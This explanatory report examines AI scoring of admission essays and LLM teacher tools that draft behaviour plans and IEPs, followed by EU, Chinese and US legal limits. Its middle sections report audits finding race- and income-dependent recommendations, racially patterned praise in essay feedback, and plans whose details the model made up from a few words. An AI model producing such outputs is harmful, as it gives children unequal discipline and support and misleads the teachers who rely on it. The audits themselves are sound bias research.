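Human readers may also be unable to tell when an essay was written with AI. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* looked at 815 applicants to one US medical school in 2023–24 and found no clear link between estimated AI use and getting an interview or a place. The uncertainty is wide, though, so there could still be a preference for essays that people wrote themselves.

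The 2023 study has had little follow-up. The closest thing to a replication is a University of Pennsylvania student project, *Using AI to Quantify Personal Qualities from College Applications* (DiMasi, 2025), which tried the same model on 1,724 full-length essays. An independent team would need to follow applicants who knew that software was scoring them and see whether the scores still predicted graduation.

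Chalkbeat's *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* (2023) describes an AI tool for reading application essays that was still "a long way off" from use in admissions. But Applerouth's *AI Will Soon Be Reading & Evaluating Some College Admissions Essays*, a tutoring company's blog post, cites a survey of more than 300 people in higher education, 48 percent of whom said their college planned to use AI to review essays. Such surveys are weak evidence, and this figure covers plans rather than actual use.

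Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that a model trained on past essays and the university's scoring guide would replace one of the two people who scored each applicant's short essays. A second person reads the essay if the human's and model's scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. This catches cases where one of them misjudges an essay, but not cases where an essay misleads both.

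*Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education* describes GRADE, a program that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used until 2020 to estimate each graduate applicant's chance of admission from its past decisions. GRADE didn't make the final decision, but it reduced the number of applications that staff read in full. A system like this can match a department's past choices very accurately and copy any unfairness in them.

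## Language models that write behaviour plans for pupils

AI teaching assistants turn a teacher's few words about a pupil into a page or more of writing. The teacher fills in a short form or types a request, the software adds its own instructions, and a language model writes a behaviour plan, a report comment or a discipline notice.

Teachers may give these tools very little information. Khanmigo, an assistant from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, has a tool that drafts individualized education programs (IEPs), the legally binding documents that set out what a US school will provide for a pupil with a disability. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, typed 13 words into the tool's four boxes and got full drafts in which the model had made up the rest.

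A behaviour plan written by a language model is a judgment of a child, even though it contains no score. Suppose a teacher writes that a boy shouts when she asks him to read aloud. One plan might treat him as defiant and recommend consequences, while another might treat him as embarrassed and recommend help with reading. To choose between them, the model has to decide why he shouts without having met him. A plan is also harder to check than a dropout score. It contains no prediction that could turn out to be false, so nobody can calculate its precision.

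### The Common Sense Media test

In August 2025 Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, published a risk assessment of four AI tools for teachers: Khanmigo, Curipod, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini in Google Classroom. It tested MagicSchool and Gemini on behaviour plans. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that researchers ran the same prompt, about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names associated with White people and 50 times with names associated with Black people. Half the names in each group were male and half female.

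Gemini's plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and "consistent positive reinforcement". Lakeesha's plan called for "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Kareem's plan recommended only defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours.

Some of these differences are slight. Responding to aggression immediately is ordinary advice, and positive reinforcement always means rewarding behaviour that adults want. Kareem's plan is the most worrying of the three because it gives his teacher less guidance, omitting both rewards and what to do when he is aggressive. Chalkbeat and Prothero's *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (2025) quote examples without counts, so neither shows how large the average difference was.

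Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Prothero that the plans for Black-coded names seemed "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He noticed the differences only when he compared all of them with all the plans for White-coded names.

Suppose a tool recommends removing the pupil from class in 20 percent of plans for White names and 40 percent of plans for Black names. A teacher who gets one plan can't learn anything about bias from it, because both kinds of plan are common for both groups. If she generated ten plans for each group, she would expect two removals for White names and four for Black names, a gap that chance often produces. With 50 plans for each, she would expect 10 and 20, a gap that chance rarely produces, but no teacher generates 100 plans for the same pupil under different names.

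### What the companies did

Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the findings. Google nevertheless turned off the Google Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to "Generate behavior intervention strategies" while it did more testing. MagicSchool said its platform already warned users about bias and told them not to enter pupils' names. It also said it was working with Common Sense Media on detecting bias. MagicSchool's website had promoted the assistant as "an unbiased tool to aid in decision-making for restorative practices".

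Either company could settle the disagreement by running the prompt a thousand times with each set of names and publishing the plans. Torney thought the problem was serious enough that companies should consider removing their behaviour-plan tools until they had improved them.

Google's change was small, since a teacher can type the same request without the shortcut. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found in January that Gemini's version for schools would still draft IEPs, notices removing a pupil from school and "stay-away" notices, many of them with significant errors of fact or policy. Gemini would also write manifestation determinations, which decide whether a pupil's misbehaviour resulted from a disability and can affect whether the school may impose a long suspension.

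MagicSchool's advice to leave out names is sensible and would have removed the cue that this test varied, but it doesn't remove other cues. The Hechinger Report points out that many school platforms already hold information such as a pupil's past marks and language status, and that AI built into them may have access to far more than a teacher would think to type.

### Different help for the same child

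Hardy's test of Khanmigo in July 2024 gives the counts that are missing from the news coverage of the Common Sense Media test. He described a pupil in a third-grade maths class who was "struggling in class" and "good at sports", and changed only the word for the child's race. To get different plans from the same words, he added or removed spaces. After he discarded duplicates and six plans that were for sixth-grade reading instead, he had 69 left. They differed as follows:

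| What the plan included | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23 plans) | White (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching in a small group or one to one | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Timers to keep the pupil on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Chances to lead in class | 40% | 57% | 24% |

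The White child mostly got extra teaching and the Black child mostly got behaviour management, although Hardy had not mentioned any misbehaviour. The White child also got fewer chances to lead. All 69 plans included rewards for good behaviour.

The test was deliberately crude. Hardy typed the child's race into the disability category box, which no competent teacher would do, and mentioning sports may have encouraged stereotypes. The 69 plans also came from three nearly identical prompts, so they are weaker evidence than plans for 69 different children would be. But a gap of 28 to 81 percent in extra teaching is too large to dismiss.

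Khanmigo gave the same plan each time for exactly the same input, but a stray space could change the plan. Two children described in the same words could get different help because one teacher typed an extra space, which makes the plans unreliable even where race plays no part.

Between 57 and 86 percent of the plans in each group recommended training for school staff, which does not belong in a child's IEP. An experienced teacher would delete that recommendation, but it is much harder to notice that a plan leaves out small-group teaching, because nothing on the page is wrong.

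### Suspension or detention

Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether models punish Black girls more harshly than White girls. They asked each model to invent profiles of two girls who were "acting out", such as Erin and Latasha, and to assign them suspension or detention. They ran 240 prompts per scenario and calculated the suspension rate for Black-named girls minus the rate for White-named girls.

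The difference was 16 percentage points for GPT-4o, 14 for Llama-3.1-70B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model always gave the two girls different punishments, a difference of 16 points would mean that it suspended the Black-named girl in 58 percent of pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's difference of 4 points could have been due to chance. No model treated Asian-named girls significantly more harshly than White-named girls, and only GPT-4o treated Latina-named girls significantly more harshly, by 12 points. When the researchers asked which girl was guilty of a misdemeanour and which was wrongly accused, no model was significantly more likely to pick the Black-named girl as guilty.

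GPT-4o also did well when asked directly to rate girls of each race. It rated Black girls lower than White girls on traits such as "defiant" and "danger to others", and higher on "sweet" and "kind". A company that checked for bias only by asking direct questions would have concluded that GPT-4o slightly favoured Black girls.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the models made up the misbehaviour as well as the punishment. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B had Latasha fight a classmate and damage property, while Erin talked back to teachers. Given those stories, suspending only Latasha is reasonable. The bias was in the stories, which a teacher using one of these tools would supply herself.

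*Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline* (2025) gave ChatGPT 3.5 ten discipline referrals, each in five versions that described the same misbehaviour by a pupil of a different ethnicity. Four experienced educators rated the advice 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5, and most of it didn't change with ethnicity. But after a cafeteria fight, the first suggestion was "suspension" for the White pupil and "immediate suspension" for the others. For repeated defiance, only the White pupil's advice mentioned referral to outside support. For frequent disrespect, ChatGPT suggested trying restorative approaches before suspension for every pupil except the White one. Ten referrals are too few to show a pattern, and ChatGPT's wording also changes from one run to the next.

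### Too much praise

Bias can also appear as praise. For *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) prompted GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to give feedback on 600 essays by eighth-graders, changing only a sentence about the writer. If the prompt described the pupil as Black, the models more often called the writing "great" or "powerful" and linked it to personal experience. If it described the pupil as White, they wrote more about evidence and argument. They wrote "I love your confidence" to girls and gave boys more advice about reasoning.

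The researchers measured these changes by finding the 20 words most typical of feedback for each kind of pupil and counting how often they appeared. Labelling a pupil as having a learning disability raised the share of that label's typical words, such as "easier" and "simpler", from 3.3 to 6.6 percent. Calling the pupil Black raised the share of that label's words from 1.0 to 2.9 percent. These figures don't measure how much less a pupil would learn from the changed feedback. Simpler words may also be right for some pupils with learning disabilities.

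When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and inconsistent, which is reassuring because a teacher is much more likely to type a name than a race. But the way pupils speak can also be a cue. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models the same sentences in Standard American English and in African American English. All 19 judged the African American English versions angrier and less professional. The study was not about schools, but a referral that quotes a pupil's exact words could have the same effect.

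### Newer models and fuller descriptions

Most of these tests used models that are now more than two years old. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested six newer ones in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026): GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini Flash 3.5, DeepSeek v3.2 Chat and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner. Each model played a school counsellor and answered questions about pupils on a scale from 1 to 4, such as how ambitious a pupil's plans after school should be. The researchers compared the answers for "a student" with those for, say, "a low-income student".

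Family income had the largest effect. When the models had no other information about the pupil, they rated low-income pupils 0.59 points lower in planning for life after graduation and affluent pupils 0.39 higher, a gap of almost one point. Race had mixed effects. Black girls got more ambitious college advice than the unlabelled student, while Hispanic boys did worse in decisions about gifted programmes. About 15 percent of all the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

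Bias also varied by model. GPT-5.2 showed significant bias for only one of the 14 groups, working-class pupils, while Grok 4.1 Fast favoured affluent pupils and marked down poorer ones the most. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of teaching materials written by older and newer models, also found income effects in every model, ranging from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations, but the direction of any disability bias depended on the model.

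The average bias was 0.19 points when the description was vague and 0.07 when it included facts such as marks and attendance. Models apparently fill the gaps in a vague description by guessing from the label. This suggests that schools should give these tools detailed records, but the detailed descriptions included counts of disciplinary incidents, and teachers may record more of those for Black pupils who behave no worse. A model that relies on the record might then add little bias of its own while repeating the school's. DeepSeek Reasoner was an exception, as its biases didn't shrink when it had the facts.

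These averages come from decisions about opportunities, such as course placement and college advice. They don't show that GPT-5.2 would be equally fair in recommending punishments.

### How teachers compare

Teachers are biased too, as the 6.6-point racial gap in Jayanti Owens's video experiment showed. ScienceBlog describes an earlier study in which teachers read about a pupil who misbehaved twice. They rated the repeated misbehaviour as more severe and deserving of harsher punishment when the pupil was named Darnell or Deshawn than when he was named Greg or Jake.

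Human bias seems to follow a similar pattern. According to the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Summary* of research on suspensions, the gap in suspensions between Black and White pupils persists after adjusting for earlier offences and family circumstances, and is concentrated in subjective offences such as insubordination. ChatGPT 3.5 was likewise consistent about drugs in a locker and inconsistent about defiance. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that teachers, especially White ones, overpraise minority pupils' writing and withhold criticism for fear of seeming racist.

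Teachers do not always favour the majority. *Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) compared German pupils' scores on anonymously marked tests with ratings from teachers who knew them. The gap between ethnic minority pupils and the rest was smaller in the teachers' ratings.

GPT-4o's 16 points and the teachers' 6.6 are not comparable measures of bias, because GPT-4o invented its pupils and chose between two of them, while the teachers reacted to one boy on video. None of these studies gave teachers and models the same cases. A future study could do so by writing up Owens's videos as short referrals and giving them to teachers alone, to a model alone and to teachers who use the model. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, has a similar aim for marking pupils' work and was due to end in July 2026.

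Without an AI plan, a pupil may also have no plan at all. Lee and colleagues found that school leaders in the southern US district they studied most commonly responded to an incident with a single punitive action. A Black pupil whose AI plan offers routines, rewards and regular check-ins could be better off than with no plan, provided somebody carries it out, even if a White pupil's plan is better still.

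A bias in a popular tool can affect pupils in thousands of schools, not just those of one teacher. But a company can test its tool on ten thousand invented pupils over a weekend and fix the problems it finds, which is impossible with a teacher.

### How many teachers use the plans

About a third of US teachers use AI at least weekly, according to a Walton Family Foundation and Gallup survey cited by Chalkbeat. A RAND survey found that teachers use it to develop IEP goals and to think of ways to accommodate pupils with disabilities. Neither finding shows how many behaviour plans AI writes or how often teachers edit them. Where teachers edit inside the tool, the companies could estimate how often they edit the plans by comparing the model's text with the version the teacher saved.

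Teachers may edit these plans too little because of what Prothero describes as automation bias, the human tendency to trust automated suggestions too much. Torney worries most about new teachers, who may lack the experience to spot a bad plan. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against using AI for behaviour plans, IEPs or progress reports, because these require information from several sources over a long time and the tools work from very little information.

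Torney's advice about lessons suggests a less strict rule. He doesn't recommend asking an assistant to adapt a lesson for different pupils, but thinks one can save a lot of time for a teacher who has already decided how to adapt it. Similarly, a teacher who has talked to the boy who shouts, and knows that he can't read the page, could safely let a model help word the boy's plan.

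## Legal limits in the European Union, China and the United States

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban, in Article 5(1)(f), applies to companies that sell such systems and to schools that use them, so no school in the EU could lawfully run the system that graded pupils in Hangzhou in 2018.

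According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), lawmakers gave two main reasons for the ban. They doubted the science of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they thought pupils and workers were in too weak a position to object. Better software might resolve the scientific doubts, but it would not make it easier for pupils and workers to object.

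### Where the EU ban stops

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly but applies the ban only to software that uses biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour such as the face, voice, posture, typing rhythm, heartbeat or brain signals. The data need not identify the person, so a school couldn't avoid the ban by blurring faces.

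In the European Union, it is illegal for schools to use cameras that rate students' boredom. The European Commission lists inferring "the interest and attention of students" among the prohibited uses. The Jinhua headbands would almost certainly be illegal in the EU too, since they inferred attention from brain signals. A language-learning app that infers emotions is lawful if a pupil chooses to use it at home, but not if the school requires it.

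A camera that only counts raised heads is probably outside the ban. The Commission excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the software uses them to infer an emotion. A screen could therefore lawfully show "88 heads up" but not "93 percent engaged", even if the same camera produced both. A vendor could rename its output and leave the head teacher to infer engagement. The narrower system that the Hangzhou school described in 2019, which marked down only pupils lying on their desks, might also fall outside the ban.

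Software that looks for signs of distress in pupils' essays is not covered, because written words are not biometric data, but it would be covered if it inferred distress from how the pupils typed.

The ban doesn't cover exam-proctoring software that tracks eye movements to detect cheating, as long as the software doesn't also infer emotions such as anxiety. The separate rules for high-risk systems still apply to it.

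The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers approved medical devices, such as an aid that helps an autistic pupil understand other people's feelings, but not general checks on wellbeing. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft. Software that predicts imminent violence from a pupil's voice or gestures counts as emotion recognition, so a school would have to show that it was strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. Anyone who uses a permitted system must tell the people exposed to it (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

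As a result, using a camera to look for depression in pupils' faces would be illegal, but using software to search their diaries for it would not be, although many pupils would mind the diary search more.

Two other bans in the Act are relevant to schools. One forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The other forbids scoring people on their behaviour or character if this leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. If AI had put a Pasco County child with no police record on the list because of poor marks and a violent home, the first ban would probably apply. But Pasco's analyst matched records against fixed thresholds, which may not count as AI.

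### The high-risk rules and their delay

The Act allows other school systems but classes four uses as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or programme, or assigning pupils to one;
- evaluating what pupils have learned;
- assessing what level of education a person should receive;
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that scores application essays for admissions officers, like the model that rated perseverance and leadership, would be high-risk. So would software that recommends how much support a pupil with special needs should get, which could include some tools that draft individualized education programs.

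Much of what schools use to judge behaviour falls outside the high-risk list. The draft expressly excludes software that monitors corridors and cafeterias for bullying, unless it identifies people remotely by their biometric data. It also excludes platforms that track pupils' engagement and progress to inform teachers. The education chapter doesn't mention dropout scores, but a score like Wisconsin's, which only flagged pupils for staff to look at, resembles those platforms more than anything on the list. An essay scanner like Gaggle's doesn't fit any of the four uses either.

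One exemption in the draft looks like a mistake. If a human proctor suspects a pupil and then asks AI to confirm it, the Commission would treat the software as merely improving finished human work, so the high-risk rules would not apply. But a proctor who is already suspicious is the person most likely to accept a wrong confirmation. The Act also says that a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, and analysing one pupil's keystrokes for signs of cheating looks very much like profiling.

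The maker of a high-risk system must assess its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Schools must assign competent staff to oversee the system and tell pupils that it is being used to make or support decisions about them. Public schools must also assess its effect on pupils' rights before they start using it. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's high-risk status, because the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

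These AI Act rules were due to apply to school systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, more than three years after the Act became law in August 2024. The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies can follow to show that they comply were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

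### Enforcement in Europe

A company that breaks the emotion recognition ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros can be fined at most 140,000 euros. Each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so some state schools may face no fine.

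For the ban's first 18 months, there was little means of enforcing it. The European Commission reported in 2026 that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that countries were still appointing the authorities to enforce the ban. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points, due the previous August, had entries for eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices in September 2026, and the industries it checked included telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* ["First inspection of banned AI practices completed"], 2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine against a school or its supplier under the ban.

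That could mean that vendors are staying away from European schools, or that nobody has looked.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has been more effective in practice. In 2019 Sweden's regulator fined a local authority 200,000 kronor because one of its schools had used facial recognition to take attendance for 22 pupils. The families had agreed to the trial, but the regulator ruled their consent invalid because pupils depend on their school. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined Bocconi University in Milan 200,000 euros over its online proctoring software. The GDPR also covers the essay scanners and corridor cameras that the AI Act's education rules leave out, although regulators must assess each case individually.

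### China: rules about identity

The Chinese education ministry responded to classroom cameras in September 2019, after photos appeared to show China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing using facial recognition. Lei Chaozi, head of its science and technology department, said the ministry would "curb and regulate" the technology in schools (BBC News, *China to curb facial recognition and apps in schools*). He told schools not to collect unnecessary data on pupils, and the ministry appointed an expert panel and issued guidelines limiting what education apps could collect (South China Morning Post, *Artificial intelligence is watching China's students*).

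China's education ministry advised schools to be careful with facial recognition but did not ban it. Global Times' *Top education authority pledges to limit use of facial recognition systems* (2019) reported that the ministry hoped schools would adopt such systems "prudently", which implies that adoption would continue.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classes all personal data about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to process it. But an organisation doesn't need consent to process data that is necessary for its legal duties, and a school could argue that supervising lessons is one of those duties. The law also lets people refuse a decision that software makes alone if it has a major effect on them, though a weekly attention score that no one formally uses may not count as a decision.

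Rules that the education ministry issued in the same year forbid schools from publishing pupils' marks and rankings. They also forbid schools from looking through pupils' letters, diaries, emails or other online messages, except on grounds set by law. Under the written rules, a Chinese school would find it harder to justify a product like Gaggle than an American school would, but this comparison doesn't account for how often officials enforce them.

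The most specific rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since 1 June 2025. An organisation that uses facial recognition must:

- have a specific purpose and a real need for it;
- tell people what it collects, why and for how long;
- get a parent's consent for children under 14, where it relies on consent;
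- assess the effects beforehand and keep the assessment for three years;
- offer another way to prove identity to people who refuse.

Niulanshan photographed pupils for its attention system without telling them why, which would clearly break the second of these rules today. A university that took attendance by facial recognition would have to offer students an alternative.

The main gap in the measures is their definition, which covers only technology that uses a face to identify somebody. Software that labels a face "sad" or counts raised heads without identifying anyone falls outside it. This is easy to exploit in a classroom, where pupils usually sit in the same places. If a system reported that seat 14 was distracted for nine minutes, the teacher would know who that was. The general data law would probably still apply, because the pupil is identifiable, but the measures' detailed safeguards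 would not.

The measures also have smaller gaps. A 16-year-old can consent without a parent, and may find it hard to refuse a teacher. Organisations must register with the authorities only once they store 100,000 people's faces, which no ordinary school will do. Research and the training of algorithms are exempt, so a company could use pupils' faces to improve its software without following the measures.

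In 2025 China's education ministry also issued guidance on generative AI in primary and secondary schools, telling teachers not to enter pupils' personal information into such tools. The guidance does not address whether software may judge a child. As of 2026, no national rule appears to ban attention scoring in Chinese classrooms or set conditions for it.

### The United States: old laws, new software

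Congress has never passed a law about software that scores pupils' behaviour or character. Schools and vendors instead rely on four laws written for other purposes.

FERPA, the 1974 student-records law at issue in Pasco County, lets schools share records with school officials without parental consent. This exception also covers a company if it does work that school staff would otherwise do, uses the records only for that work, and is under the school's direct control in how it handles them. A district can therefore give Gaggle access to every pupil's files without asking parents.

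FERPA gives parents a useful right that few seem to know about. They can inspect their child's records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading, which should include any alert or risk label the school keeps. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families cannot sue under FERPA. The main penalty is the loss of federal money, which would hurt pupils most. The education department never imposed it in the law's first 50 years, so schools have little to fear from ignoring FERPA.

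The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) is the law districts cite as requiring surveillance. It applies to schools that get federal discounts on internet access, which range from 20 to 90 percent, so few can afford to lose them. These schools must monitor what minors do online and filter out obscene images. But CIPA doesn't define monitoring or require schools to track identifiable children, so a teacher who walks around the computer room might well satisfy the monitoring requirement.

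Vendors sell much more monitoring than that as a way to comply with CIPA, and nervous administrators have reasons to agree. Schools don't lose their discounts for monitoring too much. If a student dies, a district that bought software can tell the family's lawyer that it tried to prevent the death, although it may be in a worse position if the software sent an alert that nobody read. The senators who investigated the companies in 2022 urged the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the discounts, to clarify what CIPA requires.

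The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission lets a school consent for the parents if the company uses the data only for education. In 2025 the commission added face templates and voiceprints to the definition of personal data. COPPA does not protect high-school pupils, whom schools monitor most closely for violence and self-harm.

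The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment may be the most promising of the four, and the least used. In programmes funded by the education department, schools may not require a pupil to submit, without a parent's consent, to a "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals certain information, including mental problems, sexual behaviour or illegal conduct. Congress had questionnaires in mind, but the wording arguably also covers software that analyses a girl's essays and reports that she may be suicidal. A court could rule that the girl submitted an essay rather than submitting to an evaluation, or that no federal programme was involved.

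The Constitution also limits public schools, and the trial over Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas, may show how far.

State laws go further, mostly on biometrics:

| State | What the law does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Has banned facial recognition in schools since 2023 | Other biometric technology, which districts may decide on; emotion software that identifies nobody |
| Florida | Has banned schools from collecting pupils' biometric data since 2014 | Monitoring of what pupils write |
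| Illinois | Requires a parent's written permission for schools to collect biometric data | Any use that the parent agrees to |
| California | Requires notice and a public meeting before a district gathers pupils' social media posts, and limits how long it keeps them | Monitoring of school accounts |
| Ohio | Since 2024 has restricted monitoring of school-issued devices | Monitoring for teaching, for threats to safety or to qualify for federal funding |

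A ban on one technology can achieve little. Florida lawmakers passed theirs after Polk County scanned pupils' irises on school buses without their parents' permission, but Gaggle alerts later led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations in the same county. Ohio's law, as passed, had so many exceptions that a district could probably keep its monitoring software, although the law looks like the strictest limit on monitoring. Its most useful part may be the duty to notify parents when a school looks at a pupil's device under some of those exceptions.

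The US state biometric laws, like the Chinese measures, are mostly about identifying people. The EU ban is unusual because it covers inferring emotions. For example, a camera that rated a class's boredom without recognising anyone would be illegal in the EU but probably legal in New York.

### Ban or regulate?

The argument for a ban starts from the fact that pupils can't refuse to be scored. Even an accurate attention score would make them perform for the camera, so passing an accuracy test couldn't make it acceptable. A ban is also easier to enforce than an accuracy requirement, because an inspector only has to check whether the system is running. Judging whether it works would require evidence that schools almost never collect.

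The strongest argument against these bans is that banning one technique pushes schools towards the next. A European school that can't buy an emotion-recognition camera can still buy a head counter and a program that reads essays. Critics also say that bans stop people from finding out whether better software would help pupils such as the quiet ones a teacher overlooks in a class of 50. This argument is weaker, because the AI Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research and requires the Commission to reconsider the list of bans every year. But the exemption doesn't let a company test its product in a real classroom, where the useful evidence would come from.

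The case for regulating these systems instead of banning them is that some of them do find children in trouble. If the United States had banned monitoring software, the mother in Keene might not have reached her daughter in time. The Commission argues that classing a system as high-risk makes people willing to trust it, because the classification ensures that the system is accurate and that its developers deal with its risks.

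However, a company can formally comply with the rules while measuring the wrong thing. It could document how closely its software agrees with human observers without ever checking whether the observers were right. For most high-risk systems, the maker does the assessment itself. Schools are supposed to provide oversight, but those most tempted by these products have the fewest staff to do it. Regulation would be much more useful if schools had to record what each flag turned out to mean, as Lawrence did.

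Banning cameras that score attention or emotion is better justified than regulating them. No school has shown that they help pupils learn, and a teacher can check whether the class has followed by asking a question. Software that scans pupils' writing for signs of suicide is the strongest candidate for regulated use, because a missed warning can be fatal, but it isn't on the EU's high-risk list.
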